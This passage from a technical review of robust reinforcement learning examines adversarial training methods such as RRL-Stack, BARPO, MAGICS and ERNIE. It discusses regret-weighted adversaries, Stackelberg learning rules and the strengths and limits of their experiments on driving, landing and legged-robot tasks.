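V* is unknown, so Huang and colleagues use the oracle agent's return as an estimate. After each change to the environment, the oracle trains until its return stops improving locally. They report that several policy updates per iteration are usually enough.

The adversary also needs the slope of V* with respect to ψ, which it estimates from the oracle's episodes with the oracle's policy held fixed. By the envelope theorem, this estimate is correct if the oracle is already optimal in the current environment. The same method fails for second derivatives, which Stack-PG uses to predict the adversary's response. V* curves upward more than the value of a fixed policy does, because the oracle readapts to each new environment. Estimates made with the policy fixed miss this extra curvature, so they understate how far the adversary will move.

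Apart from sampling noise, the oracle can only underestimate V*, since no policy beats the best attainable return. When it does, hard tasks look impossible to the adversary. Suppose the oracle earns only 3.5 in the hard environment instead of 9. With α = 0.5, the adversary's objective there drops from 3 to 0.25, and it moves to the easy environment. With α = 0.6, the objective drops from 1.8 to −0.4, and the adversary moves to the unsolvable environment. A weak oracle can therefore make training either too easy or impossible, depending on α. The risk is greatest in tasks that are hard to learn, where a designer would most want an adversary's help.

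A good oracle causes a different problem, because it can specialise. Suppose a controller must steer left in one environment and right in another, and nothing it observes distinguishes them. An oracle trained in either one earns 10. The protagonist, which needs a single policy for both, averages 5 at best. It can never remove the regret of 5 in each, yet the adversary may keep choosing these environments over ones where the protagonist could still improve.

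### What happens to the worst-case guarantee

Lowering α below 1 weakens the worst-case bound that training against a zero-sum adversary provides. Let m be the highest value of J_adv that the adversary can reach against a fixed protagonist. Rearranging the objective gives, for every ψ and any α above 0,

J(θ,ψ) ≥ [(1−α)V*(ψ) − m]/α.

At α = 0.5, this means the protagonist's return falls short of the best attainable return by at most its largest regret. In the three-environment example the largest regret is 6, so the return is at least 4 in the easy environment, 3 in the hard one and −6 in the unsolvable one, where the bound is useless.

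Losing the guarantee for the unsolvable environment does no harm, since no policy could do better there. The loss matters in an environment where every policy does poorly but the protagonist does worse than it could. If we add a harsh environment where the protagonist earns 1 and the best attainable return is 5, its regret is 4. An adversary with α = 0.5 then keeps training the protagonist in the hard environment, even though the protagonist already earns 3 there and could raise its return in the harsh one fivefold. The adversary switches to the harsh environment only after h has passed 5. If the protagonist can't reach that point, it never trains in the harsh environment. A designer who cares about the worst solvable case might prefer α between 2/3 and 5/6, where the adversary starts with the harsh environment. As the protagonist improved, though, the adversary would leave that environment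 for the unsolvable one.

### A leader can gain by doing worse

Regret also gives a protagonist that leads an odd incentive. In RRL-Stack the protagonist maximises its return, while the adversary, at α = 0.5, maximises regret. Compare two policies in the three-environment example:

| Policy | Return in easy (regret) | Return in hard (regret) | Adversary picks | Leader's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
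| 1 | 9 (1) | 7 (2) | hard | 7 |
| 2 | 7.5 (2.5) | 7 (2) | easy | 7.5 |

Policy 2 is never better than policy 1 and is worse in the easy environment, so the designer would want policy 1. A leader that anticipates the adversary's response still prefers policy 2, because policy 2's mistakes in the easy environment lead the adversary to keep choosing that environment.

A protagonist that ignores the adversary's response has no such incentive, because policy 1 does at least as well in any fixed environment. A leader that minimised regret wouldn't have it either, since policy 1 has the smaller maximum regret. For a fixed ψ, maximising the return and minimising regret give the same gradient in θ, because V* doesn't depend on θ. The gradients differ only when the protagonist's update includes the correction for the adversary's response. Stack-PG's correction is noisy and damped, so it may be too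 imprecise for the protagonist to exploit this in practice, but a more accurate correction would make the problem worse.

### Tuning α automatically

Huang and colleagues also offer a way to set α during training, which they describe as optional. Let g₁ be the adversary's gradient for lowering the protagonist's return and g₂ its gradient for raising the oracle's return. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 for problems with several objectives, picks the α between 0 and 1 that minimises

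½‖αg₁ + (1−α)g₂‖².

The resulting direction maximizes the smaller of the two objectives' gains. Without the limits on α, the solution is α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁)/‖g₁ − g₂‖². For example, if g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), α is 0.2 and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step improves both objectives at the same rate. With equal weights, the rates would be 2 and 0.5. In each iteration, the program moves α only part of the way towards its new value, which smooths out noise.

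Tuning α automatically removes a parameter to search over, and in the lunar-landing task it did about as well as the best fixed values. A fixed α sets how much one return counts relative to the other, whereas the tuned α depends on the lengths of the two gradients and gives the longer one less weight. The adversary therefore no longer has a fixed objective, so the equilibrium definitions don't apply directly.

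The rule can also stop the adversary in two cases where a designer may not want it to. If g₁ and g₂ point in exactly opposite directions, so that every harder task is also less solvable, some α makes the combined gradient zero and the adversary stops regardless of the regret. If the protagonist fails in all nearby environments, g₁ is zero and the rule sets α = 1, which gives no weight to g₂, the only gradient that could lead back to a task the protagonist can learn. The smoothing only delays this.

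### Too strong even when the task is solvable

RRL-Stack addresses the danger that the adversary makes the task impossible. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) argues that an adversary can also be too strong when the task stays solvable. In this paper, the adversary changes what the protagonist observes. In state s, the protagonist sees a nearby state ν(s) and acts on that, while the true state and the physics stay the same. In the paper's theoretical model, the adversary may only show states that call for the same optimal action as the true one. Some optimal policy then performs as well with the adversary as without it, so robustness and performance don't conflict in principle.

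Training against a full-strength adversary can reduce performance when there is no attack. Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on four walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, for both. Full-strength adversarial training searches for the observation that hurts the current policy most, then updates the policy at that observation. This is close to a zero-sum game with the protagonist as leader, but having the right order of play did not prevent large losses. Without any attack, the adversarially trained policies earned 32% less reward than the ordinarily trained ones in Hopper, 56% less in Walker2d, 68% less in Ant and 72% less in HalfCheetah.

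A toy problem from the same paper shows how this can happen. There are two states and two actions, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. The best policy takes the first action in both states, so the adversary can't hurt it, and its value averaged over the two starting states is 1.03. The adversary can't hurt a policy that always takes the second action either, but that policy's value is only −0.65.

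An ordinary learner that starts from the poor policy can improve by taking the first action more often in state 2, which always helps. With the adversary present, this change lowers the value, because the adversary swaps the states and the policy then takes the first action in state 1, where it does harm. The learner could make swapping useless by raising the probability in both states together, but by the paper's formulas the value then falls from −0.65 to about −0.94 before climbing towards 1.03. Every small step away from the poor policy lowers the worst-case value, so a gradient method stays there. Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies in a simple problem of this kind get stuck in this way.

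Their convergence theorem is consistent with this. For full-strength training over K updates, it bounds the average squared gradient of the worst-case return by

4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2L_θψ²δ/μ.

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient, Δ is the gap between the initial and the best worst-case return, and L measures how quickly the worst-case gradient can change. L_θψ measures how strongly the adversary's choice affects the protagonist's gradient, δ is the adversary's distance from its best response, and μ measures how sharply the adversary's problem curves. The first term shrinks during training, but the second remains unless the adversary's search is exact. The theorem assumes that the adversary's problem is strongly curved, which Li and colleagues concede may not strictly hold for deep networks. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can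 also happen at a policy that is far from the best.

### A milder attack on observations

Li and colleagues' remedy is BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation), which changes the adversary's goal. The adversary can still change the observation only within the limit ε, but it now looks for the change that most alters the protagonist's distribution over actions. BARPO measures this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The protagonist then maximises its return under this attack.

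Such an adversary is often weaker than the worst case. Suppose one false observation makes a walker lead with its left foot instead of its right, which is harmless, and another makes it lean slightly too far and fall. The KL adversary may choose the harmless one because it changes the action more. Li and colleagues justify the measure with a theorem about attacks found by gradient steps on the return. For these attacks, the return lost is at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence. But these attacks are already harmful, so the theorem doesn't show that the attack with the largest divergence does much harm.

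Two further settings limit the adversary. The limit ε grows linearly from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training, and the protagonist can mix its ordinary objective with the adversarial one, giving the adversarial one a weight κ. The table gives returns without an attack, then under the most damaging of six test attacks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Full strength | KL adversary only | KL adversary plus ordinary objective |
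|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

In all four tasks, training against the milder adversary gave a higher return under the worst test attack than training against the full-strength one. This should not have happened if full-strength training had solved its optimization problem, so the result supports the view that its policies were stuck, although the test attacks differ from the training attack. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest task, full-strength training reached a return of 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary training and 6,177 for training against the KL adversary alone.

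Mixing in the ordinary objective explains part of the recovery. When Li and colleagues added it to full-strength training as well, the return without an attack was within 7% of BARPO's, or above it, in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The KL adversary itself helps under attack, where BARPO's worst return was higher than this variant's by 19% in Hopper, 8% in Walker2d, 193% in HalfCheetah and 138% in Ant. The results also depend heavily on the weight κ. In HalfCheetah, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raised the return without an attack from 3,843 to 5,133 but cut the worst return from 3,436 to 749. As with α in RRL-Stack, the designer has to decide how much return to give up for protection when setting κ.

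The table also rests on less data than it may appear to. Li and colleagues trained each method 17 times per task but reported results for only one, the median agent, and ran the two most compute-intensive attacks on that agent alone.

BARPO is a general-sum leader-follower formulation, so the correction for the adversary's response would matter throughout training. Li and colleagues omit it, treating the adversary's choice as fixed during the protagonist's update. Their gains are therefore evidence for changing the adversary's objective and don't depend on anticipating its response.

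### Budgets, groups of adversaries and curricula

The simplest restraint is a fixed budget, such as a maximum force, a maximum change to an observation or a range of friction coefficients. The adversary can stay fully zero-sum, and the worst-case bound holds for everything within the budget. However, the right size is hard to choose. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary may set physically impossible parameters. To raise its worst-case return, the controller has to sacrifice performance in conditions it will meet. BARPO shows that even a well-chosen budget may not be enough, since the full-strength alternative it was compared with had the same budget, ε.

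Dong and colleagues leave the adversary's budget unchanged and make the objective less pessimistic. They train a group of adversaries and have the protagonist maximise its average return against the k most harmful. Suppose three adversaries have settled on the easy, hard and unsolvable environments from the earlier example. With k = 1, the protagonist trains only in the unsolvable environment and learns nothing. With k = 2, half of its episodes come from the hard environment, so it can improve, though the other half are wasted.

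Averaging over the worst k adversaries weakens the opposition only while those adversaries differ. Each can search the whole permitted set, so if all found the same worst disturbance, the average would equal the worst case. The softening therefore depends on incomplete or varied searches and isn't guaranteed by the objective itself. In tests against newly trained adversaries, the method's normalised return was 0.84 in Hopper, 0.52 in HalfCheetah and 0.68 in Walker2d, compared with 0.54, 0.19 and 0.34 for RARL. RARL had a single adversary, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the milder objective from the benefit of searching with several adversaries.

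A bounded-rationality curriculum starts with a deliberately imperfect adversary and gradually improves it. The adversary can, for instance, choose an environment with probability proportional to exp(−J/T), where the temperature T sets how often it makes mistakes. With the returns of 9, 3 and 0 from the example, the probabilities are as follows.

| T | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 34% | 47% |
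| 3 | 4% | 26% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% | 95% |

At high temperatures the protagonist trains on every environment and can learn the solvable ones before the adversary becomes too strong. This could help it avoid traps like the one in the toy problem, since it may already have a good policy when the adversary reaches full strength. But as T approaches zero, the adversary becomes the zero-sum worst case again, and in the toy problem it chooses the unsolvable environment. A curriculum doesn't change this end point, so it still needs either a budget that excludes impossible tasks or a final temperature above zero.

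## How did the first direct comparison with zero-sum training turn out?

Huang and colleagues tested RRL-Stack on two tasks, merging onto a motorway and landing a spacecraft with delayed controls. To their knowledge, they were the first to treat the deployment of a robust policy as a Stackelberg game. In both tasks, RRL-Stack's protagonists performed better under changed conditions than protagonists trained in a zero-sum game. The milder adversary probably explains most of the motorway result. The evidence for the implicit gradient comes from a single experiment on the landing task.

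### The methods they compared

The experiments combine two formulations of the game, zero-sum and RRL-Stack, with four learning rules: GDA, the "maximin operator", LOLA and Stack-PG. Under GDA, the protagonist and the adversary take turns making one update each. The maximin operator, which Huang and colleagues take from Tessler and colleagues, gives the adversary three updates for each of the protagonist's. A further baseline trains the protagonist without an adversary.

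| Learning rule | Zero-sum | RRL-Stack |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | yes | yes |
| Maximin operator | yes | yes |
| LOLA | yes | no |
| Stack-PG | only as the setting α = 1 | yes |

No run combines RRL-Stack with LOLA, so the experiments can't show whether Stack-PG's matrix inversion, its most computationally demanding step, improves on LOLA's simpler correction.

Unless Huang and colleagues state otherwise, the policies are small networks with two hidden layers. All agents learn by policy gradient with the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate. Each plot combines five policies trained from different random seeds, and each policy plays 48 test episodes. They report the returns only in plots, so the exact sizes of the differences are not available.

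### Merging onto a motorway

The protagonist drives a car that has to merge from a ramp onto the main road. It fails if it hits another car or reaches the end of the ramp. The other car can only drive in the middle lane, while the protagonist can change lanes. The other car accelerates in proportion to its aggressiveness, which the adversary sets at every time step.

Huang and colleagues compared protagonists trained in three ways on this task: with RRL-Stack and Stack-PG at α = 0.5, in the zero-sum game with the maximin operator, and without an adversary. During training, they measured each protagonist's return on a road with no adversary.

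Training without an adversary was fast and stable, but the other car never collided with the protagonist in training, so the protagonist didn't learn that the other car was dangerous. The protagonist's policy did poorly once the other car behaved differently.

In the zero-sum game, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's return then fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there for the rest of training. The return was measured without the adversary, so the protagonist, which had learned to drive to the end of the ramp, was failing even when nobody blocked the road.

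The RRL-Stack protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and immediately continue to the leftmost lane, out of the other car's reach. Huang and colleagues tested all three protagonists with the other car's aggressiveness ranging from 0 to 10. They report that RRL-Stack had the highest average return "by a large margin" and a much smaller variance, and that neither of the other two protagonists was robust across that range.

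### What the motorway test can and can't separate

The motorway comparison changes the adversary's objective, the protagonist's learning rule and the amount of adversary training all at once. After 20 protagonist updates, the zero-sum adversary had received about 60 updates and the RRL-Stack adversary about 20. A zero-sum run with GDA would have removed the difference in training, but the motorway results do not include one.

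The baseline isn't purely simultaneous play either. It updates the adversary three times for each protagonist update, which, on Garrido-Merchán's account of learning speeds, goes some way towards making the protagonist the leader. The motorway test therefore compares two approximations of a game in which the protagonist leads, and they differ most clearly in the adversary's objective.

There is also a theoretical reason to credit the objective. Huang and colleagues report that a blocked lane makes the task unsolvable. If every policy then gets the same minimum return, and the adversary can block the lane whatever the protagonist does, all policies have the same worst-case return. Driving to the end of the ramp would then be as good a solution to the zero-sum Stackelberg game as any other.

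The implicit gradient could not help a protagonist in that position. When the lane stays blocked under small changes to the adversary, the return doesn't depend on θ, so the plain gradient is zero. The mixed second derivative M is also zero, which removes the correction. Stack-PG might delay the collapse by changing the earlier training, but there is no better commitment for the protagonist to make. Giving the adversary a reason to leave the lane open creates a better commitment.

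The comparison lacks a run of RRL-Stack with GDA on the same road. If that run also learned to merge, the adversary's objective alone would be enough to explain the success, whereas a failure would suggest that the learning rule also contributed.

The test over aggressiveness levels shows robustness to a range of drivers, which is useful for deployment, but it doesn't measure the worst case, because an adversary can change the other car's behaviour from one time step to the next and time its acceleration to block the merge. To estimate the worst-case return, the researchers would have to freeze each protagonist and train a new adversary against it. Huang and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show whether accounting for the order of play improves the worst-case return.

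### Landing with delayed controls

The second task modifies LunarLander, a standard problem in the OpenAI Gym toolkit in which an agent has to land a spacecraft. The protagonist can fire the left, right or main engine, or shut all of them off. At each time step in training, the adversary delays the protagonist's command by 0 to 10 steps, whereas at test time the delay stays fixed for the whole episode.

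The changing delay makes training harder than a fixed delay of the same average length. If one command is delayed by five steps and the next by four, both are due at the same moment, and if the next is delayed by fewer than four, it is due first. A fixed delay keeps the commands in order, so the protagonist can learn to act a set number of steps early.

Huang and colleagues plot results only for delays of 0 to 4. The adversary could choose longer delays, but every method had low returns at those. Within the plotted range, RRL-Stack with Stack-PG did better than the baselines, particularly at delays of 0 to 3.

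This fits the design of RRL-Stack. If the oracle agent can't land with a delay of eight steps, the adversary gains little at α = 0.5 by choosing that delay. The protagonist then trains mostly at delays where a good landing is possible. But a weak oracle could also steer the adversary away from delays that a better policy could handle, and the low returns of all the trained policies don't show which delays are unsolvable.

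### Changing α while keeping Stack-PG

Huang and colleagues trained LunarLander protagonists with Stack-PG, using five fixed values of α (the weight on harming the protagonist) and the automatic tuning rule.

| α | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 0 | not robust |
| 0.4 | robust across delays |
| 0.5 | robust across delays |
| 0.6 | overly conservative |
| 1 | overly conservative |
| tuned automatically | comparable to 0.4 and 0.5 |

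The run at α = 1 is the most informative about the Stackelberg formulation, because the game is zero-sum but the protagonist still follows the implicit gradient. The protagonist's policy was too conservative, so anticipating the adversary's response did not make up for an adversary rewarded only for making the protagonist do badly. This agrees with the matrix game at the start, where moving first made the protagonist more cautious.

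The plot behind these descriptions shows returns but no separate measure of caution. A protagonist that hovers because landing is risky and one that never learned to land could both score badly. The result is good evidence that zero-sum training with Stack-PG performed worse than RRL-Stack with Stack-PG, but weaker evidence that caution was the reason.

The α = 1 run could also show whether the implicit gradient improves on GDA in the zero-sum game. Huang and colleagues include zero-sum GDA among their baselines but do not discuss how it compares with Stack-PG at α = 1. That comparison would come closest to testing the leader-follower ordering by itself, because the adversary's objective and powers would be the same in both.

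At the other end, the result for α = 0 provides little evidence about the learning rule, because the adversary then ignores the protagonist, so M is zero and Stack-PG becomes an ordinary policy gradient. The adversary also has a strong incentive to remove the delay, so the protagonist trains much as it would without an adversary and unsurprisingly lacks robustness.

For intermediate values, α scales M directly because only the first term of the adversary's objective depends on θ. It also changes the curvature of that objective and the policy the adversary learns. The sweep therefore shows the effect of α on the whole method, some of which comes through the correction.

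There seems to be little room to raise α above 0.5, since the results deteriorated between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower limit of the range that worked could be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, because Huang and colleagues tested no values in between. They ran the motorway task only at α = 0.5, so it is unclear whether the same range would work there. Automatic tuning succeeded, which is encouraging for a designer facing a new task, but that result, like the sweep, comes only from LunarLander.

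### Changing the learning rule while keeping RRL-Stack

Huang and colleagues tested the learning rule separately by keeping the formulation fixed at RRL-Stack with α = 0.5 and training LunarLander protagonists with GDA, the maximin operator or Stack-PG. They report that Stack-PG made training more stable and significantly reduced the variance of performance compared with both alternatives. They say this agrees with work on generative adversarial networks, where anticipating the opponent also made training more stable.

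The adversary had the same objective in all three cases, so its mildness can't explain the difference. The maximin result also suggests that updating the adversary three times per protagonist update does not replace the correction in this task, as theory predicts for a general-sum game such as RRL-Stack.

Still, the correction may have helped by slowing the protagonist relative to the adversary rather than through anticipation. Stack-PG's second derivatives are noisy and could have made the protagonist's gradient noisier. Because Adam rescales its steps, noisier gradients produce less movement in any consistent direction. The average step falls to about 32% of its noise-free size when the noise is 3 times as large as the average gradient, and to about 10% when the noise is 10 times as large.

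Results on learning-rate ratios in zero-sum games show that slowing the protagonist can alone make training more stable. Huang and colleagues could test whether this explains Stack-PG's stability by running GDA with several lower learning rates for the protagonist. If Stack-PG remained more stable than the best of these runs, anticipation would be the more likely cause. The maximin operator provides only one other ratio, 1:3, and does so by training the adversary more rather than the protagonist less.

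### How far five seeds go

Five seeds are enough to detect a large difference in average return. If two methods were equally good, all five policies from one would score higher than all five from the other in only 2 of 252 equally likely arrangements, or 0.8% of the time. A "large margin" on the motorway could easily produce such a split.

Differences in variance are much harder to establish. With five policies per method and normally distributed returns, one standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. Much of Huang and colleagues' evidence for the learning rule is Stack-PG's reduction in variance, which they call significant without mentioning a statistical test.

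The 48 test episodes per policy make each policy's average more precise, but they can't replace more training runs. If the returns of single episodes had a standard deviation of 100 and the true averages of different policies had a standard deviation of 50, the standard error of a method's average over five policies would be about 23. Running ten times as many episodes with the same policies would reduce it only to about 22, while training 20 policies would reduce it to about 12. For comparison, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task.

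### The oracle's computing bill

RRL-Stack also has to train the oracle agent, but the plots don't account for this training. The horizontal axis of the motorway training curve counts the protagonist's iterations, not the oracle's.

Suppose the oracle makes five updates per iteration and each update needs a new batch. RRL-Stack with Stack-PG then collects seven batches: one played by the protagonist, one played by the oracle for the adversary's update, and five for the oracle's training. Zero-sum GDA could use just one batch if both players learned from the same episodes, and zero-sum training with the maximin operator would need four if every update used a new batch.

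On the motorway, more computing time would probably not have helped the zero-sum protagonist, which made no progress after the adversary blocked the lane. In LunarLander, the extra time might have been used to train the zero-sum methods for longer or to keep the best of several runs. The comparison of learning rules within RRL-Stack is fairer in terms of computing time, because GDA, the maximin operator and Stack-PG all need an oracle, although Stack-PG also has to compute second derivatives.

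Both tasks are also small. The adversary chooses one quantity per time step, either an aggressiveness level or a delay, whereas some of Pinto and colleagues' adversaries pushed several parts of a simulated robot's body at once. Neither task was used in that earlier work, so RRL-Stack and the original RARL results have no benchmark in common.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the RRL-Stack experiments. Several papers test related ideas, but they change the task, the algorithm or the role of the adversary, so they can't confirm the motorway or LunarLander results.

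The closest comparison is *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023), which trains a simulated one-legged hopper against a disturbing adversary. It adds a total-derivative update for the leader to MADDPG, an existing method for training several agents together. Under adversarial attack, its hoppers significantly outperformed those trained with ordinary MADDPG. This supports the idea that a leader can benefit from anticipating the adversary, but the experiment has no equivalent of RRL-Stack's α.

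The same paper tried an approximation that needs less computation, in which the adversary took ten times as many update steps as the hopper. This improved the leader's results by only 11% on average. Like the maximin result in LunarLander, this suggests that extra adversary updates are a weaker substitute for the correction. The evidence is indirect because the approximation also used a different algorithm, PPO rather than MADDPG.

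*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) makes the policy the leader and an attack on it the follower, after finding that the usual form of the same adversarial training could be quite unstable. The attack is a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, and the method has no separate adversary policy with an oracle to keep its tasks solvable. It estimates the product of the Hessian and a vector with only two extra passes through the network, so it doesn't have to build the full Hessian.

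*Stackelberg Policy Gradient*, a separate paper that shares its name with Huang and colleagues' algorithm, reports a less favourable result. It compares leaders, followers and simultaneous learners in zero-sum and general-sum games. Leaders did better during training, but when the trained agents played each other in a tournament, leaders and followers performed about as well as simultaneous learners. A leader's advantage over the opponent it trained with may therefore disappear against new opponents. Huang and colleagues tested their protagonists without the training adversary, which partly guards against this problem, but they didn't test them against new adversaries that could learn to exploit them.

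## Do later systems show the same benefit?

Three later systems add a Stackelberg update to robust or competitive training. Their papers all report a benefit from it, but they don't all test the same idea. MAGICS, by Wang and colleagues, gives the implicit gradient to the network that estimates returns, not to the protagonist. ERNIE, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, differentiates through a short attack on what the agents observe. ST-MADDPG, from *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, gives the implicit gradient to one of two competing robots and is the closest of the three to Stack-PG.

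| System | Leader | What the leader anticipates | Comparison that removes only the anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | the return estimator | the responses of protagonist and adversary | MAGICS without the estimator's correction |
| ERNIE | each agent's policy | a few gradient steps of an attack on its observations | the same attack, treated as fixed |
| ST-MADDPG | either player | the other player's best response | MADDPG |

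### MAGICS puts the critic first

Stack-PG estimates its gradients from the returns of whole episodes. Actor-critic methods add a second kind of network, the critic, which predicts the return from a given state. The policies, or actors, then climb the critic's prediction. MAGICS has a critic with parameters ω, a protagonist and an adversary, and it arranges them in three levels:

minimise L(ω,θ,ψ) over ω, where θ maximises J(ω,θ,ψ), and ψ minimises J(ω,θ,ψ) in response to θ.

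J is now the critic's prediction of the return. L is the critic's error, the mean squared difference between its prediction at one step and the sum of the reward received and its prediction at the next step. The adversary moves last because Wang and colleagues want a worst-case safety analysis, in which the disturbance can react to whatever the protagonist does.

An ordinary critic treats the policies as fixed while it corrects its predictions. If it raises its prediction for lunging forward, for example, the protagonist lunges more often, the adversary learns to trip the protagonist, and the critic has to predict returns in situations it has rarely seen. A critic that acts as the leader takes this reaction into account. Zheng and colleagues had already tried the idea with a single policy and no adversary.

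Between protagonist and adversary, MAGICS uses no implicit gradient, only GDA with a large enough learning-rate ratio τ. The critic therefore treats them as two simultaneous followers, and its implicit gradient is

dL/dω = ∇_ω L − h₁ᵀ H⁻¹ h₂.

H contains the second derivatives of J with respect to both policies' parameters. The term h₁ measures how a change in the critic shifts the policies' gradients, and h₂ measures how a change in the policies affects the critic's error. The critic's error is a different quantity from the return, so the game between the critic and the policies is general-sum, and the correction persists even when both policies respond optimally.

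A critic update with the correction takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one when the base algorithm is A2C, which learns only from fresh episodes, and about 10.5 times as much when it is SAC, which reuses stored experience. Wang and colleagues cut the SAC figure to about 1.8 by replacing H with an empirical Fisher matrix, built from products of gradients with themselves. This matrix never has negative curvature, but H should curve downward for the protagonist and upward for the adversary. Unless the program restores the signs, the correction for the protagonist's response can point in the wrong direction.

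### What the MAGICS theorem requires

Wang and colleagues prove that MAGICS converges with probability 1 to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium of the three-level game, under these conditions:

- Training starts close enough to the equilibrium.
- τ exceeds some finite threshold.
- The critic's learning rate shrinks relative to the protagonist's until it is negligible beside it.
- The gradients vary smoothly, their sampling errors average to zero and both learning rates shrink slowly, as in Fiez and colleagues' theorem.

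They also extend to this game Fiez and Ratliff's result that other resting points become unstable when τ is large enough.

The theorem covers more of the real algorithm than the results Huang and colleagues cite for Stack-PG, because it includes the critic and needs only a finite τ. Two of the gaps remain, because the leader's gradient is biased and training has to start near an equilibrium. The theorem also requires the critic to learn most slowly, whereas in standard actor-critic theory the critic learns faster than the policy so that its predictions stay up to date.

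The proof includes the claim that J curves downward in θ at the equilibrium, but the definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium doesn't imply this. Where the claim holds, the two policies are at a differential Nash equilibrium, which attracts GDA at any τ. The stability argument doesn't appear to rely on this claim, but the equilibria where a fast adversary is necessary are the ones without this downward curvature.

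### The simulated tests of MAGICS

Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS on two simulated tasks. In the first, the protagonist swings a pendulum upright and holds it there while the adversary applies an opposing torque. In the second, a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah tries to run as far as possible while the adversary twists its feet. They compared MAGICS with an ablation that drops the critic's correction but keeps the faster-learning adversary, and with a baseline in which all learning rates are equal. Each method's protagonist then played against the adversaries from all three methods, and the table gives the range of its results.

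| Task | MAGICS | No critic correction | Equal learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C (wins) | 67–79% | 36–41% | 53–60% |
| Pendulum, SAC (wins) | 63–81% | 52–83% | 60–80% |
| Half Cheetah, A2C (reward) | 968–1,122 | 285–326 | 336–409 |
| Half Cheetah, SAC (reward) | 1,444–1,557 | 1,207–1,229 | 990–1,021 |

Comparing the first two columns shows the effect of the critic's correction. With A2C, it roughly tripled the runner's reward, but it helped less with SAC. On the pendulum with SAC, the protagonist trained without the correction did slightly better against the baseline's adversary, winning 83% of the time compared with 81%. Under strong disturbances, the A2C runner trained with MAGICS learned to turn a fall into a roll and get back on its feet, while the baseline runner stayed on its face or back and wriggled.

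The last two columns are the relevant ones for the order of play between protagonist and adversary, because the ablation has a faster adversary and the baseline doesn't. With A2C, the faster adversary made the protagonist worse in both tasks, against all three opponents. With SAC, it helped the runner and gave mixed results on the pendulum. The comparison is imperfect because making all rates equal may also change the critic's rate. Still, the results don't generally support the idea that a faster adversary alone makes the protagonist more robust. In these experiments, a critic that anticipates both policies gave more reliable gains.

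Wang and colleagues also point to the pendulum with A2C, where MAGICS's win rate against its own adversary is 38 percentage points above the ablation's. A protagonist can win more of these games because its opponent is weak, so it is fairer to compare protagonists against the same opponents. MAGICS's protagonist was still the strongest by that measure, but its adversary was weaker than the others. The three protagonists won 58% of their games against it on average, compared with 55% against each of the others. Wang and colleagues also tested the best runner against the strongest and weakest baseline adversaries, and it lost little, but they report no test in which a new adversary trains against a frozen protagonist.

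### A robot dog and a tug of 120 newtons

For a real robot, Wang and colleagues replaced the sum of rewards with the smallest safety margin during the run. The margin turns negative when the robot fails. Ignoring discounting, a run with margins of 5, 2 and 7 has a return of 2. The adversary tries to push this minimum below zero.

MAGICS trained a safety policy for the Unitree Go-2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints and a 36-dimensional state, and compared it with one trained by ISAACS, an earlier neural safety method in which the critic and the two policies take turns following their own gradients. Both methods trained their policies in simulation for 1.5 million steps against tugs of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged the real robot from different angles. The robot stayed up for the whole 25 seconds with the MAGICS policy, under a peak force above 120 newtons, but fell with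 the ISAACS policy under tugs that peaked below 120 newtons.

Surviving more than twice the training force on real hardware is a good sign, but the test is closer to a demonstration than a comparison, because a person cannot repeat the same tugs and Wang and colleagues give no failure rate over repeated trials. The result also depends on more than the policy. Each robot ran inside a safety filter, which uses the critic's value estimate to decide when the learned safety policy should take over. MAGICS changes how the critic learns, so its robot may have stayed up partly because the filter activated the safety policy at better times. MAGICS and ISAACS also differ in both the critic's gradient and the policies' learning rates, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

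### ERNIE anticipates a short attack

ERNIE trains teams of cooperating agents, such as the traffic lights of neighbouring junctions. For each observation o, the attack searches for a small change δ that alters the policy's output as much as possible, and the policy pays a penalty proportional to

R = D(π_θ(o + δ), π_θ(o)),

where D measures the difference between the two outputs. The penalty pushes the policy to act similarly in similar situations. The method's theory supports this: if a policy's output changes by at most L_π per unit of change in the observation, then noise of size ε costs it at most 2L_πε/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 20,000, so the bound says little about the actual loss in long tasks, but it does shrink in proportion to L_π.

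The ordinary version finds δ with K gradient steps, then holds it fixed when updating the policy. Because the attack depends on θ, the Stackelberg version differentiates through all K steps when computing the policy update. Fiez and colleagues discuss this unrolling for a learning opponent, and here it is applied to an attack.

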